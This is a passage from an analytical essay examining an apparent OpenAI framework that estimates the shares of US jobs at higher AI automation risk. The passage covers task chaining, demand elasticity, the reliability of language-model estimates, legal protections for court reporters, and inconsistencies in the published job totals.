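The other paper, Demirer, Horton and colleagues' *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), is about the order of steps in a job. A data scientist defines a question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI could do the middle three steps as one chain, leaving the data scientist to check only the report. Checking a long chain takes about as long as checking a short one, but each added step makes the whole chain less likely to succeed.

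As an invented example, suppose AI succeeds at each of the three steps with probability *p*, a check takes 20 minutes, and every failure means another attempt and another check. Checking each step takes 3 × 20/*p* minutes on average, while checking only the end of the chain takes 20/*p*³. At a success rate of 50%, checking only the end is slower (160 minutes against 120), but at 90% it is much faster (27 minutes against 67). It becomes faster once the success rate passes about 58%. Better AI may therefore change little for some time and then suddenly make it worthwhile to automate several steps together.

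Two occupations with the same exposure can also differ greatly in how easy they are to automate. In the February version of their paper, Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer does background research and prepares slides and examples in one block before the class, so AI can do these steps together. A tutor does similar work between exchanges with a student, which leaves AI fewer steps to do in a row.

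In the October version, Demirer and colleagues test this idea by combining the 2023 exposure labels with data on Claude use. They took the order of steps from business processes documented by practitioners, and used a language model to order O*NET tasks. For a given share of exposed steps, AI did less of the work where those steps were more scattered. It was also more likely to do a step if it did the neighboring ones. The results fit the theory, but they are correlations, and the usage data come from one company's AI.

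Richmond accepts that the framework may overstate how far AI will replace workers and that adoption may come in jumps. Chaining could also lead to more automation than an exposure score implies, because an employer may give AI a step that a person does better to avoid interrupting the chain. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, gives another reason to expect jumps. Automating the first few tasks in a closely linked group adds little output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more.

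On average, only 10% of working time in the high-risk group is unexposed, compared with about a third in the reorganizing group. Gans and Goldfarb's argument therefore probably applies to fewer high-risk jobs, but in some of them the last 10% could still keep people employed. That depends on whether the employer can drop those tasks or give them to AI later, or will still need a person to do them. The exposure score counts those tasks the same as any other four hours of the week.

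## The second test: whether cheaper work brings enough new demand

Higher productivity lets a firm produce the same output with fewer people, but if its prices fall, higher sales may create work for some or all of the others. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, argued that journalists and even expert commentators overstate how far machines replace people, partly because they ignore this second effect. The framework's second test compares the two effects for each occupation that passes the exposure test.

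### The arithmetic of a 10% gain

The following calculation is a textbook approximation, not OpenAI's formula. If exposed tasks take up a share *s* of an occupation's time and workers become 10% more productive at them, those tasks take 1/1.1, or about 91%, of the time they took before. The labor needed for the same output then falls by about 0.091 × *s*.

The extra demand depends on three other numbers. Labor's share of total cost (*c*) determines how much cheaper the product becomes to make. Pass-through (*p*) is the part of that saving that reaches customers as a lower price. The demand elasticity (*e*, written here without its minus sign) turns the lower price into extra sales. Together they give:

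net employment effect ≈ 0.091 × *s* × (*e* × *c* × *p* − 1)

In an invented design studio, exposed tasks fill 70% of working time. A 10% productivity gain on those tasks cuts the labor needed by 6.4%. Wages are 60% of the studio's costs, so its costs fall by 3.8%. It passes on 80% of the saving, which lowers its prices by 3.1%. With an elasticity of demand of 0.7, sales rise by 2.1% and employment falls by about 4.2%. With an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by 4.6% and employment still falls by 1.8%. The studio needs an elasticity of about 2.1, or 1 ÷ (0.6 × 0.8), to keep everyone employed.

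The break-even elasticity varies a lot with the other two numbers:

| Labor's share of cost | All savings passed on | 80% passed on | 50% passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Exposure and the 10% change the size of the net effect but not its sign, so neither affects the break-even point. The sign determines whether an exposed occupation joins the growing group.

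The familiar rule that employment grows when elasticity is above 1 holds only if labor is the sole cost and customers get the whole saving. The scale on Richmond's chart of American elasticities ends at 1.8, so if every occupation had the design studio's costs and pricing, and demand responded only to price, the growing group would be empty. That group contains 12% of jobs, so the framework must either assume more favorable conditions or count extra demand that does not come from lower prices.

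### How OpenAI estimated demand

For each occupation, Richmond gave a language model the title, description, tasks and work activities listed in O*NET. The model identified what the occupation produces, such as legal advice or restaurant service. It then estimated how much more of that product or service people, firms and governments would buy over the next two to three years if the price fell by 10% and the quality stayed the same.

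The report describes this step inconsistently. The main text says the model was GPT-5.4 and presents the result as a response in "demand for workers". The appendix says it was the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, which had to estimate demand for the output and ignore demand for workers. The appendix is probably more reliable, because it is more detailed and matches the European version on what the model estimated.

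Demand for output can grow without demand for workers growing too. National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs* contrasts software engineers, whose numbers could grow as software gets cheaper, with chief executives, since each company needs only one. Customers may also produce the extra output themselves. The first-time programmers Chatterji described, for example, add to the amount of code but not necessarily to the number of developers.

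Richmond also instructed the model to give a higher elasticity where a lower price would bring in new buyers, more frequent use or more customization, and a lower one where public budgets, legal mandates, emergencies or insurance payments fix the quantity. These rules are sensible, but they partly determine the answers. When the model rates demand for firefighters as unresponsive to price, it is mostly applying the rule about emergencies, so that plausible result is weak evidence that it can estimate less obvious cases.

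An occupation's group depends on more than the elasticity. In the appendix to the European report, Richmond describes a separate round of estimates for a 10% productivity gain on exposed tasks. The direct effect is the change in labor needed if output stays the same. The scale effect is the labor added by lower prices, faster delivery, better quality, wider access and new uses. The net employment effect is the sum of the two.

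This broader scale effect could explain how some occupations grow even when demand is not very sensitive to price. A law firm that answers in an hour instead of a week may gain clients even if it charges the same. But including this effect adds guesswork to the model. Richmond had no separate data on how much of a productivity gain reaches customers as lower prices, and calls the European estimates "structured model-based priors rather than observed or causal employment estimates".

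The American report defines the net effect the same way and lists elasticity as an input, but does not explain how elasticity enters the calculation. It also does not publish the direct and scale effects for each occupation, so outsiders cannot check whether the direct effects match the occupations' exposure or how much of the extra demand comes from price.

### The estimates and the published research

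OpenAI has published only a few of the American elasticities. Home health aides and housekeepers are at −0.8, childcare workers at −0.7, and teachers between −0.3 and −0.45. Richmond lists graphic designers and software developers among the most elastic occupations and puts physical therapists, editors and dental hygienists in the middle, without giving exact values for the most elastic group. For Europe, the median elasticity is about 0.7, which is below every break-even point in the table above. Richmond agrees that a response of this size would not fully offset the labor saved.

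Richmond considers the American values "largely consistent" with the economics literature and offers two comparisons. The first is with a 2013 paper by David Autor and David Dorn, which Richmond cites as observing that demand for manual work is often relatively inelastic. Elasticities of −0.7 and −0.8 are inelastic in the usual sense, as is any value between 0 and −1, but they are not low compared with the other estimates. Richmond names home health aides among the least elastic occupations, yet their elasticity of −0.8 is about twice the figure for teachers. If the American median is similar to the European one, demand for home health aides is slightly more elastic than demand for the typical occupation.

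The other comparison is with *Oligopsony and Collective Bargaining*, a study of teachers by Angerhofer, Collard-Wexler and Weinberg (2025). Richmond reports its elasticity as −0.72 and places the study in Wisconsin, but the data come from Pennsylvania. More importantly, the −0.72 is an elasticity of demand for labor, while Richmond's figures describe how much more schooling people would want if it were cheaper. Angerhofer and colleagues modeled school districts that divide a fixed budget between teachers and everything else, such as buildings, computers and other staff, and estimated how many fewer teachers a district hires when each teacher costs more.

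Even if the two measures were comparable, they would not agree closely. Richmond's values for teachers are only about 40% to 60% as large as the study's estimate, which ranged from −0.68 to −0.80 across versions of the analysis.

The mix-up probably does not affect how the framework treats teachers. Suppose AI makes teachers more productive and districts respond as they would to cheaper teachers. If the cost of a given amount of teaching falls by 5%, a district with an elasticity of −0.72 would buy about 3.6% more teaching but need about 5% less labor for each unit, so the number of teachers would fall by about 1.4%. The net effect is negative on either estimate. However, the comparison gives little support to the elasticities for other occupations, and none to the high values on which the growing group depends.

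### How far to trust a language model's estimates

Richmond's method follows "the spirit of" *GPT as a Measurement Tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Harvard University. They built a software package that prompts GPT with the same question about every document in a set and turns the answers into data. For example, it can rate how populist each of several hundred speeches is on a scale from 0 to 100. On more than 1,000 classification tasks that people had already labeled, GPT was usually about as accurate as an individual human rater.

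Besides comparing GPT's ratings with people's, Asirvatham and colleagues reworded their questions in 100 ways and found that the new ratings usually correlated with the originals at around 0.9. They also checked that GPT was responding to the text and not guessing from context. When they removed the passages about the environment from reports on American counties, the ratings for environmental regulation fell by 81%, while those for an unrelated business tax changed by less than 10%.

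These are good reasons to trust GPT to measure what a document contains, but Richmond used it to estimate a price elasticity, which is not in an O*NET profile. A graphic designer's profile, for example, lists tasks such as preparing layouts but has no prices or sales, so the model has to supply the elasticity from what it learned in training. Some of the package's other tests come closer to this task. GPT's ratings agreed with county credit scores and World Values Survey results, which suggests that it has learned useful things about the world. But Asirvatham and colleagues did not test price elasticities, and they write that validation "remains necessary".

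Many of their checks also rely on correlation, which can be high even if every estimate is too low. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, studied this problem in a related setting. They compared 4,501 ratings from a survey of American workers with scores from 33 language-model set-ups. The workers rated AI answers to tasks from their own occupations on a nine-point scale, where 7 meant just good enough to use without edits.

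All 33 models did better than chance at judging which of two answers workers had rated higher. But the share of answers they judged good enough ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, while the workers accepted 61.1%. GPT-5.4-mini, the model named in Richmond's appendix, scored answers an average of 2.5 points lower than the workers did. It was off by almost exactly the same amount on a second set of tasks, so having it score more answers would not have averaged the error away.

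Models could also misjudge the share of acceptable answers even when their average error was small. GPT-OSS-120B rated the answers only 0.12 points higher than the workers did on average, but it accepted 78.4% of them because its scores were bunched near the cutoff. When Lyu and Thompson adjusted the models' scores to match the workers' average, the share of acceptable answers was still typically off by 10.7 percentage points. They could nearly eliminate that error only by using the workers' ratings to correct for the cutoff itself. Richmond has no comparable set of measured elasticities for making such a correction.

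The study does not show that GPT's elasticities are too low, or how far off they might be, because grading an answer is a different task from predicting sales. Each answer also had only one human rating, so some of the disagreements could be the worker's mistake. The distinction between getting the order right and getting the level right still matters here, because the framework depends on the level.

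Suppose GPT estimates elasticities of 0.6, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.5 for four highly exposed occupations, and the break-even point is 1. Two join the growing group. If all four estimates are 20% too low, the true values are 0.75, 1.13, 1.38 and 1.88, and three should have joined it. If all four are 20% too high, the true values are 0.5, 0.75, 0.92 and 1.25, and only one should have. The order stays the same, so this kind of error wouldn't affect an exposure ranking, but here it changes whether an occupation is predicted to gain or lose jobs.

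When the elasticity is close to 1, a small error in it can also change the sign of the net effect. In an occupation with 90% exposure, where labor is the only cost and customers get the whole saving, an elasticity of 0.9 gives a net effect of −0.8% and an elasticity of 1.1 gives +0.8%. A language model is unlikely to estimate the elasticity that precisely for an occupation such as event planning. The combined share of the high-risk and reorganizing groups would rise from 42% to 54% if all the estimates behind the growing group were too high, and would fall if many of the others were too low.

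Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, used AI exposure scores from different frontier models in the same analysis of labor-market outcomes. The estimated county-level effect ranged from significantly negative to positive but insignificant, depending on the model. Repeating Richmond's demand estimates with several models would show how many occupations get a different result on this test when the model changes. OpenAI has not published such a comparison for the framework.

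Richmond reports that elasticity and exposure have very little correlation, and takes this as a reason to measure both. That is fair if the elasticity estimates are accurate. But estimates that were mostly random error would also have little correlation with exposure, so the low correlation cannot confirm their accuracy.

### Evidence from firms and workers

If lower costs are creating enough demand to protect jobs, firms that use AI should be keeping or adding staff. Some evidence suggests they are. In the European report, Richmond cites the European Central Bank's analysis of a 2025 survey, which found that firms using AI were not reducing employment on average compared with other firms, and that those using it intensively or investing in it were more likely to be hiring.

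This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about whole occupations. Growing firms may be more likely to buy new technology. A firm that cuts its prices can also take customers from its rivals, which protects its own jobs but puts theirs at risk. If one accounting firm wins 100 clients from another, total demand for accounting has not changed. The framework requires an estimate of how much the whole market grows, which is usually less than the growth of the firm that cuts its prices first.

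Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, measured how exposed workers' tasks were to AI and machine learning between 2010 and 2023. They found that demand for labor later fell in the more exposed tasks. Their model separates this direct replacement from indirect effects, such as workers moving to other tasks. A firm that becomes more productive may also expand and hire more people, even in an affected occupation. The results support the two-part structure of Richmond's test, but most of the period came before ChatGPT, so they don't provide the test's values for today's AI.

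The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor*, a review published in February 2026, found little evidence of economy-wide job losses through 2024 and 2025, with effects concentrated among entry-level workers in highly exposed occupations. Employment may have held steady because new demand made up for the labor saved, or because most firms have not yet saved much labor. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports 2% fewer contracts in the more exposed occupations on one freelance platform, where clients can easily do the work themselves with AI.

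Any lasting effect may take years to appear in employment and output data, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*. None of these studies measures how much more customers buy when AI lowers the price of an occupation's work, which is what the second test requires. Richmond calls elasticity the "least directly observed" part of the framework, and the European report lists this question as a topic for future research.

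### When costs fall much further

Richmond concedes that very large cost falls could outweigh even responsive demand. A 10% test cannot detect this, because elasticity may change as the price falls. For example, if logo design becomes cheaper, customers may order a second logo, but few will want twenty.

Take an invented service with 100 sales at a price of $100 and an elasticity of 1.5 at that price. Labor is the only cost, customers get the whole saving, and each $1 cut in price adds 1.5 sales:

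| Fall in price | Sales | Labor needed (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 115 | 103.5 |
| 33% | 150 | 100 |
| 50% | 175 | 87.5 |
| 90% | 235 | 23.5 |

Employment grows at first, returns to its starting level when the price has fallen by a third, and then drops quickly. By the time the price has halved, the elasticity is only about 0.4. If the elasticity had stayed at 1.5, employment would have kept growing, so the outcome depends on how soon customers have as much as they want.

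The demand test assumes a productivity gain of 10%, but larger savings are also relevant because the framework's exposure test counts only tasks whose time AI could at least halve. If exposed tasks take up 90% of the time in the invented service, a 10% gain on them raises employment by about 3%, but halving the time they take lowers it by about 8%.

The smaller gain may be more realistic over two or three years, since many firms will use AI for only some of the tasks it could speed up. Richmond thinks the larger cost reductions could be critical to AI's long-run effects but does not know how soon they will come. Until the savings are that large, an occupation like this one would belong in the growing group.

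## The third test: whether a person is still needed

The first two tests leave 42% of jobs, and the third test alone divides these into the reorganizing group (24%), whose work needs a person, and the high-risk group (18%). The sorting covers roughly 148 million jobs, so one percentage point is about 1.5 million jobs, and relabeling a single large occupation can noticeably change both percentages.

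### Three grounds and a remainder

Richmond accepts three reasons why work may need a person. The examples and shares below come from the European version:

| Ground | When it applies | Examples | Share of European occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | The job requires action in the real world, such as bedside care or field inspection | Nurses, midwives | 49% |
| Regulatory or accountability | A licensed person must approve or decide, or somebody must answer for the result | Lawyers, customs officers | 28% |
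| Relational | The value of the service depends on trust, care, persuasion, teaching or human connection | Crisis social workers, secondary-school teachers | 9% |
| None | None of the three applies | Travel agents, customer service representatives | 14% |

Each occupation gets one label. If several grounds apply, physical comes first, then regulatory, then relational. Midwives carry professional responsibility and build relationships with patients, but their label is physical because they have to provide care in person.

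The order probably doesn't affect the groups, since any of the three grounds seems to be enough to count as a strong need. But it hides any other reasons an occupation may need a person. If a robot could do a nurse's physical work, the nurse would still be accountable for the patient's safety, and the label would change to regulatory.

Richmond does not apply the order consistently. One passage in the American report gives nurses as an example of relational necessity, while another attributes their protection to physical care and accountability. Richmond also classifies teachers as relational despite saying they must be physically present in the classroom.

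According to the report's main text, GPT-5.4 categorizes each occupation, but according to the appendix, Richmond applies "structured rules" to occupational titles and descriptions. Both could be true if the rules were part of the prompt, but a fixed rule always gives the same label for the same input, while a language model might not. Titles and short descriptions also leave out most of an occupation's tasks, and a legal duty may apply to only one task.

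The test can depend on fine distinctions, as it does in human resources. Axios lists HR specialists in the reorganizing group, so under the framework their work must have some need for a person. In the European version, Richmond finds no such need for employment agents, although they give compliance advice and make decisions that can affect pay and workplace rights. The two occupations differ, but it is hard to see what rule would require a person in only one of them.

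### Court reporters and customer service representatives

Court reporters, whose transcripts a person must still certify in most jurisdictions, are Richmond's clearest case of a legal barrier. But the occupation had only 17,700 jobs in 2024, or about 0.01% of US employment, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Court Reporters and Simultaneous Captioners*. Moving all of them from one group to the other would not change the 18% or the 24% after rounding.

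Customer service representatives are a much larger group, and this test doesn't protect them. Richmond writes that AI may already be able to do nearly all of an online representative's tasks, but that many customers would still rather speak to a person. The framework defines human necessity strictly and doesn't count that preference. OpenAI is less strict on its web page, which lists customers who "want human interaction" as one reason people may remain essential.

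Counting a preference for people as a need would change both headline figures. According to the Daily Herald, the number of representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, leaving about 2.6 million. They hold about 1.7% of the jobs Richmond sorted. Moving those jobs to the reorganizing group would change the split from 18% and 24% to about 16% and 26%.

There is a good argument for the strict version. The company decides who answers the phone, so customers' preferences protect jobs only if enough customers will pay more for a person or leave when they get a machine. The fall in employment suggests not enough of them do, though companies also cut these jobs for other reasons, such as moving call centers abroad. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* projects a further decline.

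Relational necessity is hard to separate from preference, though. Richmond says that it is "largely based on what people prefer today". The European report tries to separate the two based on whether the relationship is part of the service. A therapist's relationship with a patient clearly is, but the answer is less obvious for a representative who calms an angry customer and keeps the account.

### Needed, but in smaller numbers

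A strong need for a person protects the role but not everyone who does it. Suppose 100 lawyers handle all the cases in a town, and AI lets each one handle 25% more. The same cases now need only 80 lawyers. If lower fees bring in 5% more cases, the town needs 84. Every client still has a lawyer, but 16 of the original 100 are no longer needed.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment in legal occupations will grow by 2.7% between 2024 and 2034, slightly less than the 3.1% for all occupations. This doesn't contradict Richmond, because the projection covers everything that might change employment, including economic growth, while the net employment effect covers only the response to higher productivity. An occupation in the reorganizing group could therefore grow, but by less than it would have without AI.

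The amount of protection also depends on what the person has to do. A rule that somebody must be in the room ties the number of workers to the number of classes or hearings. If a worker only has to check and sign the result, one person can cover more work as AI improves. A bill before the Louisiana Legislature would let a certified court reporter certify a transcript from a cloud-based recording without having attended the hearing. Reporters would still certify transcripts, but the state might need fewer of them. The framework can't capture this difference, because the occupation would have a regulatory ground either way.

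### How firmly the law protects jobs

On 4 December 2026, the Supreme Court of Texas weakened the legal protection of court reporters in *In re Patrick Hughey*. The case concerned a deposition, which is sworn testimony that lawyers take before a trial. A lawyer had recorded the deposition on Zoom and used Skribe.ai, a speech-to-text service, to produce the transcript with help from a transcriptionist who was not a certified reporter. The other side objected, citing a statute under which all depositions "must be reported by a certified shorthand reporter", and the trial court threw the transcript out.

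The Supreme Court ruled that when nobody has recorded a deposition in shorthand, the parties may produce the transcript by any reliable means. It did not decide whether Skribe's software was reliable, and a judge can still order a certified reporter to redo a transcript for good cause. Even so, a sentence that looked like complete protection had a large gap. GPT-5.4 could easily miss such a gap when labelling an occupation from its title and description.

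California's barrier gave way for a different reason, a shortage of court reporters. At the Lectern's *Supreme Court creates exception to statute prohibiting most electronic recording* (2026) describes an August ruling that trial courts must give people who cannot afford a private court reporter some way to obtain an official record. That includes an electronic recording if no official reporter is available, although a statute bans such recordings in most cases. In November, *LA County courts are making it easier to request recordings of some hearings* (Dangelantonio, 2026) reported that Los Angeles courts had begun to take requests. Recording a hearing that no reporter would have attended doesn't take work away from a reporter.

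Legislators can also strengthen a barrier. The Minnesota Legislature's *MN Human Oversight bill draft* would require a qualified reporter, transcriber or other authorized staff member to review and certify any court record made with AI.

Utah is testing a change in who may approve medical work. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot in which an AI agent from Doctronic can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, with physicians reviewing its output for the first 250 patients. In the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small, and the reviewing physicians worked with Doctronic. Physicians were still checking the agent's work, so the pilot had not yet shown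 that Utah could do without their approval.

If every state let AI renew prescriptions, neither percentage would probably change. Renewals are only one of a doctor's tasks, and most doctors also have to examine patients in person. A change in the law moves an occupation from the 24% to the 18% only if it removes the last reason the occupation still needs a person. Lawyers are more vulnerable to such a change than doctors. But the Bureau's projection implies only about 1.4 million legal jobs, so even if all of them moved from the 24% to the 18%, the split would be about 19% and 23%.

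Clients might still want a lawyer for the quality of the work. In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) cite an evaluation in which experienced workers accepted 49.8% of AI answers on legal tasks, the lowest rate among 22 job families. The answers came from models released between 2023 and 2025, so current models would probably do better.

### What people will accept from a machine

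Relational necessity depends on attitudes, which can change without any new law. The blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reprints the abstract of a working paper by Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School. They distinguish objections to AI's performance, which fade as the technology improves, from objections of principle, which do not.

A survey asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. Respondents accepted automating about 30% of the occupations with today's AI, and 58% if AI were better and cheaper than a person, according to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*. They opposed automating a small set of occupations however good the AI was, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, according to Harvard's D3 institute.

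For many occupations, the preference for a human worker seems to depend partly on how well people think AI works now. This supports Richmond's decision not to count preference alone. But the survey measured what people find acceptable, and they may choose differently when they are paying. Its percentages are shares of occupations, not of jobs.

The occupations most protected by the need for human relationships may contribute little to the 24%. OpenAI gives mental-health counselors as an example of jobs that could grow, and childcare is largely physical work that AI cannot do. Teaching matters far more to the total. The Bureau's figures imply roughly 10 million jobs in education and libraries, or about 7% of employment. If all of them were in the reorganizing group, and only the need for a person kept them out of the higher-risk group, losing that protection would change the split from 18%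 and 24% to about 25% and 17%. The real shift would be much smaller, because some of these jobs are probably in the less-change group and a class of children needs an adult in the room whatever parents think of AI.

### What robots would change

Better robots would weaken the physical reason for needing a person, but mostly in occupations to which this test isn't applied. Sartor and colleagues used a language model to rate how closely 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects and moving over rough ground, relate to the abilities each occupation requires. Exposure to robots was highest in construction, farming, transportation and production. Across the 22 job families, the ranking was almost the reverse of a ranking by exposure to AI, with a correlation of −0.93. They call their measure an upper bound because it doesn't account for cost, safety rules or whether the robots exist yet.

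Under the current rules, a robot that could do all of a plumber's work would not change either percentage. The exposure test counts only what language models and their software can do, so plumbers would stay in the less-change group. If Richmond added robots to the test, that group's 46% share would shrink, and plumbers would join the high-risk group unless cheaper repairs brought in enough new work or the law still required a licensed person.

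Robots could move a job directly from the 24% to the 18% only if AI can already do much of its desk work and the only remaining reason it needs a person is physical. Richmond has not published how many jobs in the 24% need a person for each reason, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how large that shift might be.

### One label for many kinds of work

A trial lawyer and a lawyer who reviews documents all day get the same label because they have the same occupation. The trial lawyer has to appear in court and answer to the client, but the reviewer's work may need only a supervising lawyer's approval, which makes that job more like those in the high-risk group.

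In the European report, Richmond writes that the label names "the dominant reason for continued human involvement, not the only one". This answers the objection that one occupation can need people for several reasons, but not the problem that the dominant reason may hold for some lawyers and not for others. Richmond also cautions that a classification does not imply the same outcome for every task, worker, employer or region. That comes closer to addressing the problem and is a fair warning about how to read the groups, but the percentages still count every lawyer in the same group.

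Even an occupation as small as court reporting includes different kinds of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts court reporters together with captioners of live television and lectures, who typically work outside the legal system. State and local governments employ about half of the workers in the combined occupation. Many of the others are freelancers whom law firms hire for depositions, and the Texas ruling affects them far more than courtroom reporters.

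Sorting individual jobs could move the figures in either direction. If one in ten jobs in the reorganizing group resembled the document reviewer's, the high-risk share would rise from 18% to 20.4% and the reorganizing share would fall from 24% to 21.6%. But some jobs in the high-risk group surely need a person too, such as a bookkeeper who answers personally for a small firm's accounts, and moving those to the reorganizing group would have the opposite effect.

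## What the 18% and the 24% count

The 18% and the 24% are shares of existing jobs. For each group, Richmond divides the number of jobs in the group's occupations by the number in all 921 occupations. If an insurance company employs ten data-entry keyers, all ten count toward the 18%, even if the company will always need at least nine of them.

Both figures are shares of jobs, not occupations, so large occupations count for far more than small ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National employment and wage data from the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* lists 3.6 million general and operations managers and 2,220 mathematicians for May 2024. Moving the managers to another group would change the percentages about 1,600 times as much as moving the mathematicians. OpenAI has not published the number of occupations in each group.

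The 18% and 24% are shares of jobs, not tasks. Exposed tasks, which AI could speed up, take up 90% of working time in the high-risk group and 67% in the reorganizing group. If everyone worked the same hours, each group's exposed tasks would account for about 16% of all working time in the country, even though the reorganizing group has a third more jobs.

The 18% is the share of US jobs that OpenAI estimates are at higher automation risk, not the probability that a given bookkeeper will lose their job. The figure would be the same even if every bookkeeper in the country were certain to keep their job.

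### Three totals for the same jobs

Turning the percentages into numbers of jobs should be simple, but OpenAI has published three different totals:

| Where the total appears | All jobs | 18% | 24% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart in the April report | 147.9 million | 26.6 million | 35.5 million |
| Chart on the April web page | 152 million | 27.4 million | 36.5 million |
| Introduction to the April report | 153.7 million | 27.7 million | 36.9 million |

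The text of OpenAI's web page gives a total of about 148 million jobs, which agrees with the flowchart but not with the page's own chart. The flowchart is probably the best guide, because it applies the percentages directly to "all 921 occupations (147.9M jobs)". That puts about 26.6 million jobs in the high-risk group and about 35.5 million in the reorganizing group. Using the report's stray 25% instead of 24% would raise the reorganizing group to about 37 million. Rounding also adds some uncertainty, since the 18% could be anything from 17.5% to 18.5%, which would change the high-risk count by up to about 740,000 jobs either way.

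The largest total clearly comes from the government's survey of employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2025) counted 154,187,380 jobs in May 2024, and 99.7% of that is 153.7 million. This explains Richmond's statement that the framework covers "99.7% of U.S. employment", but the survey leaves out the self-employed, partners in unincorporated firms, people employed by private households and most of agriculture. A freelance graphic designer or a partner in an unincorporated law firm is therefore missing from all four groups.

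The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by occupation, sex, and age*, a separate survey of households, found 161.3 million people employed in 2024. The 153.7 million jobs are about 95% of that number, but the comparison is rough because someone with two jobs counts once in the household survey and twice in the employer survey.

The total of 147.9 million jobs is harder to explain. It is 5.8 million lower than the introduction's total and only 96% of the Bureau's count, so the 921 occupations cannot cover both 147.9 million jobs and 99.7% of employment. One possible reason is that the Bureau has "all other" categories for jobs that fit no specific occupation, and O*NET has no task data for these categories as a whole. In May 2024, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,128,200 business operations specialists, 630,980 managers and 439,380 computer workers in such categories, or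 2.2 million jobs in total. The gap could exist because Richmond left most such jobs out of one total and included them in the other, but OpenAI has not confirmed this or explained the 152 million.

The missing jobs could change the percentages as well as the totals. If the shares are based on 147.9 million jobs and Richmond added the other 5.8 million, the 18% could range from 17.3% (if none of the added jobs were high-risk) to 21.1% (if all of them were). The 24% for the reorganizing group could likewise range from 23.1% to 26.9%. The true effect would be well inside these limits, since the added jobs would surely be spread across several groups.

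Newer employment figures would also change the shares, even if every occupation stayed in its group. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), published a month after OpenAI's report, counted 155.5 million jobs in May 2025. The number of home health and personal care aides had grown from 4.0 million to 4.3 million, while the number of customer service representatives had fallen.

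This makes the 18% a poor measure of progress or harm over time. If half the jobs in the high-risk group disappeared and nothing else changed, the group's share would fall from 18% to about 10%. A smaller share in a later edition could mean that fewer jobs are at risk, or that many at-risk jobs have already gone.

### Occupations that share one job count

Richmond also had to decide how many people work in each occupation, because O*NET does not record employment. The Bureau publishes employment figures for about 830 occupations. O*NET has detailed data on 923, because it divides some of the official categories more finely. Several O*NET occupations can therefore share one official code and one employment figure.

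For example, the Bureau counted 211,850 jobs in its chief executives category in May 2024. O*NET splits that category into chief executives and chief sustainability officers. Dividing the jobs equally between them would give about 106,000 chief sustainability officers, which is implausibly high. A researcher could instead assign all the jobs to the general occupation, or look for other data on how many people work in each.

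Richmond sorted 921 of the 923 occupations, and so seems to have kept nearly all the specialized ones. In the European report, Richmond uses a 2024 employment figure for each O*NET occupation, so there must be a method for dividing jobs among the occupations, but OpenAI has not published it.

Splitting a code's jobs equally among its occupations affects the results only when those occupations are in different groups. For example, if a hypothetical code had 600,000 jobs and two occupations, one high-risk and one reorganizing, an equal split would put 300,000 jobs in each group. If nine in ten of the workers were in the high-risk occupation, the correct numbers would be 540,000 and 60,000, so each group's count would be off by 240,000 jobs, or 0.16 percentage points. Several large errors in the same direction would be needed to change either headline figure by a full percentage point.

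### What a 2% fall would look like

Turning a share of jobs into a forecast of losses would require knowing how far employment will fall in each occupation and by when, and OpenAI gives neither. Its closest figures are in Richmond's chart of net employment effects, which has a scale labelled from −4% to +4%, but those values describe only the standard 10% test.

The table below shows how much the missing size matters. The percentages in the first column are invented, and each row assumes that every occupation in both groups shrinks by the same amount:

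| Fall in employment | High-risk group | Reorganizing group | Total | Share of all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.27 million | 0.35 million | 0.62 million | 0.42% |
| 2% | 0.53 million | 0.71 million | 1.24 million | 0.84% |
| 4% | 1.06 million | 1.42 million | 2.48 million | 1.68% |
| 10% | 2.66 million | 3.55 million | 6.21 million | 4.2% |
| 100% | 26.6 million | 35.5 million | 62.1 million | 42% |

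If employment in the two groups fell by 2%, they would lose about 1.2 million jobs, or 0.84% of the US total (0.42 × 0.02). The loss would be 42% only if every job in both groups disappeared.

If employment in the growing group rose by 2%, it would add about 355,000 jobs and reduce the combined loss across the three exposed groups to about 890,000, or 0.6%. This figure would still not measure the effect on the whole economy. Richmond notes that the framework does not fully capture changes in wages, effects on other occupations or new demand in related industries. Some people who lost work in one occupation would find it in another.

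The speed of job losses matters as much as their size. The Bureau's count of all jobs rose by 1.3 million between May 2024 and May 2025, slightly more than the entire loss in the 2% example. Spread over ten years, that loss would be about 124,000 jobs a year, and employers could probably achieve much of it by not replacing people who leave. If it happened in six months, many of the same employers would have to lay people off, but the 18% and 24% estimates would be the same.

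OpenAI also gives no margin of error. A statistical margin would not help much, because the main uncertainties come from Richmond's choices and GPT's judgments rather than from sampling workers. OpenAI could give a more useful range by recalculating the shares with different exposure cutoffs, language models and rules for dividing employment.

### How others retold the figures

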